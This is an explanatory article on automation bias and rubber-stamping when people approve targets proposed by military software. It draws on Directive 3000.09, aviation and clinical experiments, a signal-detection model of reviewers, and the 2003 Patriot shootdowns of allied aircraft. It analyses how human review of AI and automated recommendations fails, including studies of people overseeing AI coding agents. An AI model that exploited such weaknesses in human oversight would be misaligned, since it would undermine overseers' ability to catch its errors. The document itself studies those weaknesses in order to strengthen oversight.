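# Automation bias and rubber-stamping in decisions to use lethal force

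## What automation bias means when a person must approve an attack

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, with less checking than the evidence warrants. Psychologists described it among pilots, and later studies found it in radiologists, pathologists and medical students writing prescriptions. It now matters to armed forces because they use software to find and propose targets, and rely on a person to approve the attack and catch the software's mistakes. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that this arrangement creates a false sense of security, because putting a human in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk.

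The worst case is rubber-stamping, where a person approves recommendations almost regardless of whether they are right. To an outside observer, this can look identical to careful review of good recommendations. Telling the two apart requires knowing where in an attack a person can refuse, and then doing some simple arithmetic.

### From detection to assessment

An engagement decision is the decision to fire on a particular target, or to let a weapon fire. It comes late in the kill chain, the sequence that runs from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Suppose a drone films lorries going in and out of a walled compound. Software picks the vehicles out of the video (detection) and matches their movements to a pattern associated with ammunition supply (identification). The compound goes onto a list of proposed targets, with a priority and perhaps a suggested bomb (nomination).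 An analyst compares the entry with older photographs, intercepted calls and a register of protected sites (review). A commander authorises the strike (approval), an aircraft releases the weapon (firing), and somebody studies new images to judge what the bomb hit (assessment).

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, developing targets, executing the mission, and assessing the attack. It stresses that in practice the phases overlap and loop back. Software can advise in nearly all of them, by describing what is there, predicting what will happen next, or recommending an action. Recommendations carry the most risk of over-reliance. Reviews of the psychology literature find more automation bias when an aid makes a specific recommendation than when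 it only supports analysis.

People can stop an attack at several points. The analyst can remove the compound from the list, the commander can withhold approval, and the aircrew can abort if something looks wrong. But each of them works from what the earlier steps passed on. Software that ranks targets also determines which ones the analyst never looks at, and if the analyst and commander both read the same machine-written summary, their two approvals are closer to one check than to two independent ones.

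### Approval and veto

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by what the operator still has to do. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further input. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning the operator can stop an engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these categories to two phrases common in academic debate, "in the loop" for a human who approves and "on the loop" for a human who holds a veto.

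The practical difference between an approval rule and a veto rule is what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or unsure and so fails to act, the attack goes ahead under a veto rule but not under an approval rule.

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. It cannot fire a weapon itself. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, harm follows directly unless something interrupts the attack. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if someone believes the output and acts on it. Preventing harm from such mistakes therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

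Settings and orders can change which of these categories a system falls into. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode in which the operator engages the target and an auto-fire mode in which the system does. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission on its own, but according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target.

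The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons classifies them by what the operator formally does, which is its main weakness against rubber-stamping. A weapon may find, track, cue and prioritise targets and still count as semi-autonomous if the operator controls the decision to select them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review that many autonomous ones must pass before development and again before fielding. An operator who clicks "approve" on everything arguably keeps the weapon in the lighter category. The directive also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Just Security notes that this standard has no agreed definition. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive.

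### Two kinds of error, and trust in both directions

Experiments with pilots established two forms of the bias. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation. Suppose the lorries in the compound belong to a bakery, but the software labels the place an ammunition depot. The analyst makes a commission error by approving the strike despite having photographs that show sacks of flour. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. This happens if the depot is real but families have moved in next door, the software gives no warning, and the analyst never opens the recent images that show them. Automation complacency, which is closely related, is reduced monitoring of a machine that people assume is working. An analyst who stops sampling the raw video after three quiet weeks has become complacent, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

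People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice that is correct or more reliable than their own judgement. This often happens after they have seen the machine fail. In war it can also lead to deaths, for instance when an operator dismisses a correct indication that an approaching aircraft is friendly.

Both failings are departures from calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. Over-trust means relying on it more than that. For example, if software identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time in open desert and 60% of the time in a town, a user who trusts it at its average level will trust it too little in the desert and too much in the town. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces such mismatches to the user's experience and confidence, the design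 of the interface, and the organisation's training and rules.

Rubber-stamping is a pattern of approvals, and automation bias is only one possible cause. An analyst might equally lack time or access to other evidence, or have good reason to fear the consequences of saying no. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that bias requires contradicting evidence that a competent person in that role could realistically have recognised. They apply this to Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to list suspected militants in Gaza. If its operators had no reasonable time to verify the entries, they argue, the wrongful killings that followed were a misuse of the system, not automation bias. They also cite a survey result that over-trust can hardly explain. Many of the Canadian judges and lawyers surveyed did not think risk-scoring software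 especially reliable, but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk.

### What is wrong with deferring to a machine

The same paper opened a philosophical argument about what makes automation bias objectionable, apart from its bad outcomes. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which a person follows the machine without looking at accessible evidence against it, from a strong form, in which the person has looked at that evidence and follows the machine anyway. The weak form is negligence, a familiar moral failing. They focus mainly on the strong form, which they describe as treating the machine's judgement as more authoritative than one's own simply because it comes from the machine.

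One experiment suggests that the strong form of automation bias exists. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI help. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own estimate for the AI's. The switch improved accuracy 29 times and spoiled a correct estimate 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made their effects worse.

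An anonymous reviewer of the paper objected that this may be rational deference, since a person who is unsure of their own estimate and knows the machine has a good record can reasonably follow it. The pathology figures alone do not defeat the objection, because chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29, and a switch that helps nearly half the time is hard to call foolish. The paper gives two better replies. The first is that calibration concerns the match between reliance and the machine's real abilities, so a user's low confidence can explain over-trust without excusing it. In the paper's example, a loan officer leans towards approving an applicant with irregular income and knows that the scoring software learned from data with few such applicants, but defers to its "high risk" label because it is usually right. The officer ignored a specific reason to discount the machine in this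 case. The second reply comes from an experiment. Among players of a trust game who had independently judged a partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, against 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as an expert's made no significant difference. The stakes were nothing like those of an air strike, but the result shows people abandoning a firm view of their own on what they were told was a machine's advice.

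Deferring to the machine may be wrong partly because it undermines the operator's autonomy. An operator who believes the target is a bakery but approves the strike acts against their own belief, and one who keeps deferring as the machine's errors pile up is no longer revising their beliefs in light of the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that neither argument covers every case. Another argument puts more of the blame on institutions, because staff who must justify every departure from the software but never their agreement with it gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

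The argument most relevant to lethal force concerns the people under attack. On this view, the point of keeping a human in the kill chain is that someone can answer for the decision with reasons about the particular target. An operator who defers to the machine can say only that it has usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that a wrongful death produced this way is morally worse than the same death caused by a fully autonomous weapon. This strong claim is in tension with their concession that deference can be rational where a machine reliably beats humans at something they cannot check. Kahn gives a military example of sensible deference. Under the US Navy's manual for the F/A-18 fighter, pilots are to keep out of the loop during a catapult launch, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The comparison is limited because a catapult launch has one agreed goal, while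 an attack also requires somebody to judge whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, and a record of past accuracy does not settle that.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose a unit approved 99% of the targets its software proposed. The reviewer may be rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% if 1% of the proposals were wrong. To tell these cases apart, let *d* be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. A perfect reviewer has *d* = 1 and *f* = 0, while a pure rubber stamp has both near zero.

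If a fraction *p* of all recommendations is wrong, then the wrong share among those approved is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

This falls below *p*, the share on the unreviewed list, only when *d* exceeds *f*. Otherwise the review has not improved the list. Someone who rejects half of everything by tossing a coin has *d* = *f* = 0.5. Fewer wrong attacks go ahead, but only because fewer attacks go ahead overall, and the approved list is as unreliable as the unreviewed one.

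Suppose three reviewers each check the same 1,000 target recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. The careful reviewer catches most of the errors and rarely rejects a valid target. The hurried reviewer rejects about as many recommendations, but mostly for superficial reasons. The third reviews in name only, and occasionally rejects a recommendation without considering its merits.

| Reviewer | *d* | *f* | Wrong attacks approved | Valid targets lost | Approval rate | Wrong share of approved attacks |
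|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20 | 45 | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Hurried | 0.30 | 0.10 | 70 | 90 | 88.0% | 8.0% |
| Nominal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99 | 9 | 99.0% | 10.0% |

The careful and hurried reviewers approve attacks at almost the same rate, but the hurried one approves three and a half times as many wrong attacks and rejects twice as many valid targets. The nominal reviewer's approved list has the same 10% error rate as the machine's raw output.

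Researchers who study error detection often use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong (sensitivity, written *d′*, not the *d* above) from the general readiness to reject. Under its standard assumptions, the careful reviewer has a sensitivity of about 2.5, the hurried one about 0.8 and the nominal one zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the method to language models that oversee other systems' recommendations, and illustrates it with an overseer that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations. In the example here, such an overseer would approve one wrong attack and reject 522 valid targets. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when a valid target is rejected, which may be a day's delay for a planned strike on a warehouse, or the deaths of the people a battery was defending if the target is an incoming missile.

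### What an outsider would need to know

The approval rate equals 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*. This is one equation with three unknowns, so an outsider cannot work out *d* and *f* from a published approval rate, however precise. They would need the full log of recommendations, including the rejected ones, with the reviewer's decision on each and a reliable later finding of what the target really was. That finding is the hardest part to get, because damage assessment follows strikes and nobody routinely checks whether a rejected target was valid. Even after a strike, the evidence may lie under rubble, or the assessors may count a dead man as a fighter because the software had listed him as one.

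A small sample also makes *d* hard to estimate. If only ten wrong recommendations come to light and the reviewer had rejected three of them, *d* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.65. A military could get a better estimate by slipping recommendations with known answers into the queue, blocking any real attack on them, and counting how many of the wrong ones the reviewer rejects.

Records of how much reviewers did are poor evidence that they reviewed well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI agents that write software. The participants tested the code and read its output, but this did not turn up the specific evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. Similarly, a targeting log could show that a reviewer opened every file and ticked every box, even if the reviewer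 never found the evidence needed to identify an error.

Armed forces rarely publish figures of this kind, probably in part because the figures would help an enemy plan decoys. Together, *p*, *d* and *f* would show how often the software errs and how often its errors get past the staff. They would also be evidence in any inquiry into a wrongful strike. A force that has never paid for the follow-up investigations does not have the figures to publish. Even legislators struggle to learn how the safeguards work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies while it rewrote Directive 3000.09.

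## Experiments that separated errors of commission from errors of omission

In a laboratory, unlike in a war, the experimenter knows which of the machine's outputs are wrong. In the 1990s, aviation psychologists used this knowledge to study commission and omission errors separately. To provoke a commission error, they had a cockpit computer recommend an action that the other instruments showed to be unnecessary. To provoke an omission error, they let an instrument show a problem while the computer displayed nothing about it. The correct answer was visible in both cases, so missing evidence could not explain a mistake.

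People also overlook gauges when they have no computer to rely on. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) separated this ordinary inattention from automation bias by comparing a group that had a computer aid with a group that did the same job without one.

### Twelve traps in a simulated flight

Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the project. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, which took most of their attention, and also watched four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button. The flights were designed to include 100 of these events in total.

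Half the students had an aid, a text panel that announced events and recommended the response. On six occasions the panel stayed blank when it should have announced an event, and on six others it recommended an action that the gauges or map contradicted. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
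|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 0.18 (3%) | 2.44 (41%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | not applicable | 3.92 (65%) |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Both groups faced the same six events on the same gauges and map, so the difference between 41% and 3% comes from having the aid. The scoring was equally lenient for both groups, since any button press counted as noticing the event. The aided students also made commission errors; 46% of them followed five or six of the six wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none.

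The aid still improved performance overall. The paper's abstract reports that students without the aid did better, which is true of the events the aid failed to announce but not of all 100 events together. Unaided students made about 16 mistakes each, almost all on ordinary events. Aided students made about 11, more than half of them on the 12 events where the aid was wrong. The aid therefore prevented many mistakes on ordinary events and added a smaller number where it was wrong.

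Mistakes that cluster in this way are hard for a second person to catch if both people rely on the same aid. Skitka tested this with 144 other students, who worked alone or in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as people working alone.

Unlike the omission result, the commission result had no control group, because students working without the automated aid had no advice to follow. An unnecessary button press also did no harm, so a busy student might sensibly have pressed the button without checking. To show that people follow a machine's advice even when a wrong action could do harm, the researchers needed a more realistic setting.

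### Professional pilots and the false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), tested airline pilots who were used to "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before take-off, the experimenters reminded them that a real engine fire would show up on five indicators besides the computer's alert message. During the flight, the fire alert appeared, but the other indicators showed no fire.

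Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers count against explaining the shutdowns as simple prudence, on the grounds that an airliner can fly with one engine off while a fire can destroy it. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that the simulator had never shown. An analyst may likewise sincerely tell investigators of a wrongful strike that he or she checked evidence that was never there.

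Aviation Today reports another simulator study in which 25% of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's state automatically. The participants were professional pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator, so it is difficult to dismiss the student results as carelessness in a computer game.

### Wrong advice and wrong information in a targeting task

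Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, studied the question in a military setting. Their 18 participants worked on a "sensor-to-shooter" problem, which involves turning reports of enemy positions into an order for a particular unit to fire. They had to pick the most dangerous enemy target on a map and choose a friendly unit to engage it.

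The researchers compared four kinds of help. In one, the computer only listed the possible pairings of targets and friendly units with the relevant facts, such as distance, and left the judgement to the participant. In the other three, it offered decisions by ranking every pairing, showing the best few, or recommending just one. The help was correct 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

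Correct help of any kind made decisions faster. When the more reliable computer made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more if it had offered a decision than if it had offered only information. With the less reliable computer, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy.

The likely reason is that someone with a list of distances must still compare the pairings before choosing, which makes them look at the map again, where they may notice a wrong distance. Someone with a finished recommendation can act without comparing anything, and to check it they would have to redo the work that the computer was supposed to save. Rovira and colleagues therefore advised designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations to provide information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

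The sample was small, and the advantage of information depends on the person having something independent to compare it with. If targeting software labels a school as a barracks on the only map an analyst can see, the analyst cannot find the error by comparing targets on that map.

### Effort, authority and attention

Skitka's first explanation is that people save effort. If an aid is usually right, checking it usually changes nothing, so people stop checking. Medical students writing electronic prescriptions consulted drug references less when they had alerting software, and when the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors.

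Her own experiment only partly fits this explanation. Students with the aid did not find the task any easier than students without it did. They were also no better at keeping the target centred, so if they saved effort by neglecting the gauges, they did not noticeably put it into the joystick task.

Another explanation is that people treat the computer as an authority, or as a colleague who has taken on part of the job. People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Among the aided students, those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). But they answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

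The students underestimated the aid's reliability and still made errors by relying on it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Blind trust is therefore a poor explanation of these results, and a survey of how much analysts trust their software could miss the problem.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, because in both a person gives too little attention to the information that would expose the machine's mistake. Sometimes the person never looks at it. But in experiments with a simulated process-control system, some people opened all the readings they needed to refute a false diagnosis and still followed it, because they hadn't taken in what the readings meant. This would explain why even a complete log of opened files is weak evidence of careful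 review.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because, they argue, it suggests a single cause, usually a careless user, and so leads organisations towards training and new procedures even where these do not address the real cause. Suppose an analyst misses a clinic that the software failed to mark. The analyst may have skipped the photographs to save time, or may have studied them and taken the missing mark as evidence that the building was an ordinary house. Better motivation might help in the first case, but in the second the analyst needs to know how often the software misses clinics.

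### Conditions that make the errors more common

People watch a machine less when it performs steadily. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants steer, manage fuel and monitor an automated engine system at the same time. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse at detecting the automation's failures. The difference disappeared when participants only had to monitor the engine.

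Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, examined 40 studies and found automation bias even when people had only one task. This counts against the view, encouraged by the previous result, that people over-rely on automation only when they have several things to do. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis, not monitoring, and the advice was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the bias depends on the mental load of the decision. They also warn that the studies reported bias in very different ways, and that few tested it statistically against a control group.

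The distinction between monitoring and diagnosis is useful for targeting. An operator watching several drone feeds for an alert is monitoring, and competing demands are an obvious danger. An analyst deciding whether a building is a weapons store is doing something closer to diagnosis. A quiet room and a single file may not help the analyst much if checking the nomination means reconciling old photographs, intercepted calls and a property register.

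Even mental load does not reliably predict errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, wrong alerts led to commission errors more than half the time, and omission errors increased when the software missed a problem. Neither harder cases nor interruptions made a difference. Correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing errors, and Skitka's students also did better overall with their aid.

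The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, who ran the pathology experiment described in the previous section, also measured in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) how far each expert's final answer moved towards the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and its influence grew when time was short. Experts who were more experienced or more confident in their own unaided estimates tended to rely on the AI less. But Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier experiments, some of which found that people relied on automation more under time pressure and others that they relied on it less.

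Fatigue may matter as well. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the machine has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift.

### Why a better machine can leave people worse at catching its errors

Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes checking each recommendation and never misses an error. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the reviewer finds an error about every 100 minutes. If engineers improve the software so that one in fifty is wrong, the reviewer does the same work but finds an error only about every eight hours. The reviewer then gets little practice at recognising errors and has good reason, from recent experience, to expect the next recommendation to be right.

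More accurate software can lead to more wrongful attacks if reviewers become so much less attentive that they cancel out the improvement. The last section used *p* for the share of recommendations that are wrong and *d* for the share of those that the reviewer rejects. The number of wrong attacks approved per 1,000 recommendations is 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *d*). With *p* at 10% and *d* at 80%, this is 20. Suppose an upgrade halves *p* to 5%, but the reviewer relaxes and *d* falls to 50%. The number of wrong attacks approved then rises to 25.

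A larger improvement might outweigh the relaxation. If *p* fell to 2%, there would be at most 20 wrong recommendations per 1,000, so even a reviewer who caught none would do no worse than before. But if *d* fell to 10%, 18 wrong attacks would go through, compared with four if *d* stayed at 80%. A force that measured only the software's accuracy would see a fivefold improvement, though wrong attacks had fallen by only a tenth.

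These numbers are illustrative, since no experiment has measured how *d* changes with *p* among people approving real attacks. They are not a reason for armies to prefer unreliable software. A force that improves its software should remeasure how well its reviewers catch errors, because the *d* estimated with the old version may no longer hold.

### False nominations and unmarked civilians

In targeting, the false engine-fire message is like a false nomination, such as the bakery that the software labelled an ammunition depot. The nomination at least directs attention to the building. Anyone who opens the file has a specific claim to test, and a force can later count how many false claims its analysts accepted.

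The blank panel corresponds to a protected site, such as a clinic, that the software fails to mark, so nothing prompts the analyst to look there. The failure also leaves little trace, because logs do not normally record alerts that never appeared. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may have been an omission error of this kind.

Some evidence suggests that missing alerts are harder to guard against than false ones. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments. In a series on visual search, people had more trouble noticing an object the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, the less experienced followed more of the AI's wrongly alarming scores, but omission errors were similar at every level of experience. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation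 bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. In targeting, the nearest equivalent is a statement that no protected sites are nearby.

If this pattern holds in targeting, assigning senior analysts to the final review would do more to catch false nominations than to notice unmarked clinics. Someone would have to search for clinics, schools and homes as a separate task, whether or not the software raises an alert.

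### Do experts make these errors in their own jobs?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt that this research applies to armed forces. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise, but on tasks unlike their actual work. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none.

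These groups add up to ten positive studies, not nine, so the exact count is uncertain. The pattern is still clear enough to take seriously, and it suggests that some laboratory results reflect participants' boredom. An analyst who knows that an error could kill a family has far more reason to check than an online worker paid by the task.

Experts have nevertheless failed badly at familiar tasks. In the mammogram study, the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46% when the AI was wrong, and that of the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. When 30 physicians read heart traces with wrong automated diagnoses, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the other physicians. Participants in both studies had the right training and a realistic task, although no patient depended on their answers. The pilots who shut down a healthy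 engine are another example of experts failing at a familiar task.

The studies may disagree partly because people could check the machine more easily in some than in others. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most studies with positive results involved predicting something uncertain, which is harder than establishing a present fact. Targeting includes both kinds of judgement. An analyst may be able to confirm from a photograph that a lorry is parked in a yard, but may have nothing better than the software's score to predict whether a man seen entering the yard will take part in an attack next week.

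Romeo and Conti also describe three studies that found no general automation bias among professionals, including one with 124 police officers. People in these studies tended to show confirmation bias, accepting recommendations that matched what they already believed and doubting those that did not. This is evidence against the idea that people defer to machines whatever they recommend, but it is not very reassuring for targeting, because the software's recommendations may match what the analyst already expects. An analyst who believes that a district is full of militants will be quick to accept a nomination there, and will count it as independent support for that belief even if the software's data came from the same earlier reports.

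The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence appear to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant bias towards an advanced language model's advice even when that advice was wrong. These findings do not provide an error rate that a military could apply directly to its own analysts.

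Romeo and Conti find that professional experience is among the best protections against automation bias. But experience teaches people when to distrust a machine only if they learn which cases it got wrong. A radiologist can eventually compare a reading with the biopsy, whereas a targeting analyst may never learn that a building listed as a weapons store was a bakery. The analyst could therefore spend years approving strikes without getting better at spotting the software's mistakes.

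## The Patriot missile shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the pilot's own aircraft. Unlike many targeting analysts, an air-defence crew that shoots down an allied aircraft usually learns of its mistake, and its own side has strong reasons to investigate. The inquiries into these incidents give an unusually detailed public record of people in combat approving targets that a machine had identified.

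### How a Patriot battery identifies a target

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a set of launchers and a control van. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), two people work the van's consoles: a tactical control officer, who identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and a tactical control assistant, who fires the missile. Several batteries report to a battalion command post.

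The radar follows each object in the sky and records its movement as a "track". The battery's computer compares the track with stored flight profiles and labels it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, so it threatens the battery itself. The crew sees the label as a symbol on the screen.

The battery can also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a code. Mode 4 replies are encrypted, while Mode 1 is a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a reply may be missing because the aircraft is hostile, its transponder has failed, or the battery lacks the right codes. Patriot's computer nevertheless counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile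 missile.

Kahn and colleagues describe two settings that determine the crew's role, one for identification and one for engagement. In manual identification, the operator judges each track from its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions. In automatic identification, the computer makes that judgment. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer ranks the threats but an operator must order each shot. In automatic engagement, the system fires unless an operator stops it. A crew using automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement therefore approves every shot, but may know little about the target beyond the computer's label.

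John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where mistakes in identification are much more likely. Hawley recalls that when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that units should not use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for step-by-step human control. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

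### Many aircraft and few missiles

Patriot's mission in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, though batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles aimed at areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot crews engaged all nine, almost certainly successfully. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days.

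These numbers make even a small error rate dangerous. If the computer mislabelled only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, there would be about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of all missile alerts would be false. A crew could correctly believe that the computer almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile and still trust a missile symbol far too much. American batteries actually made 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18%, hit allied aircraft.

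### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), and they fired in self-defence. The missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

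*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army review (Hawley, 2007), puts the time available much lower, at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. A minute might be enough for a radio call to another unit, but ten seconds almost certainly is not.

The crew had little information beyond what the screen showed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They could query Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The British board thought the crew's isolation might have contributed to the codes being missing.

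The aircraft's Mode 4 had passed a ground check before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Such a failure might have disabled Mode 1 too, in which case the missing Mode 1 codes would have made no difference.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The board also found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If this crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

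This is the strongest evidence that less trust might have saved the Tornado. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16

Two days later, as Ding recounts in *Machine Failing* (2024), a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. The missile knocked out the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board's public summary adds only that the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. It does not describe what the Patriot crew saw on their screens or how long the pilot had to decide.

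The Patriot crew did not launch a missile, so the incident is not evidence of whether they would have approved an attack on the F-16. The pilot mistakenly decided to fire after a real radar lock because he or she misidentified whose radar it was.

Ding quotes another pilot who said the Patriots "were locking us up on a regular basis". A lock does not prove that the computer had labelled an aircraft hostile, but pilots who expect their own side's batteries to threaten them have a reason to shoot first. Distrust of a machine can therefore also lead to fratricide.

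### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, near Karbala in central Iraq. Two accounts of the decision to fire differ in important ways.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook White's F/A-18, one of two returning to their aircraft carrier, for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also identified a missile, and concluded that it and the troops it was protecting were the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered two launches.

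In Hawley's account, nobody meant to order a launch at that moment. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had units leave the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing until someone made them ready. When the false missile track appeared, the battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

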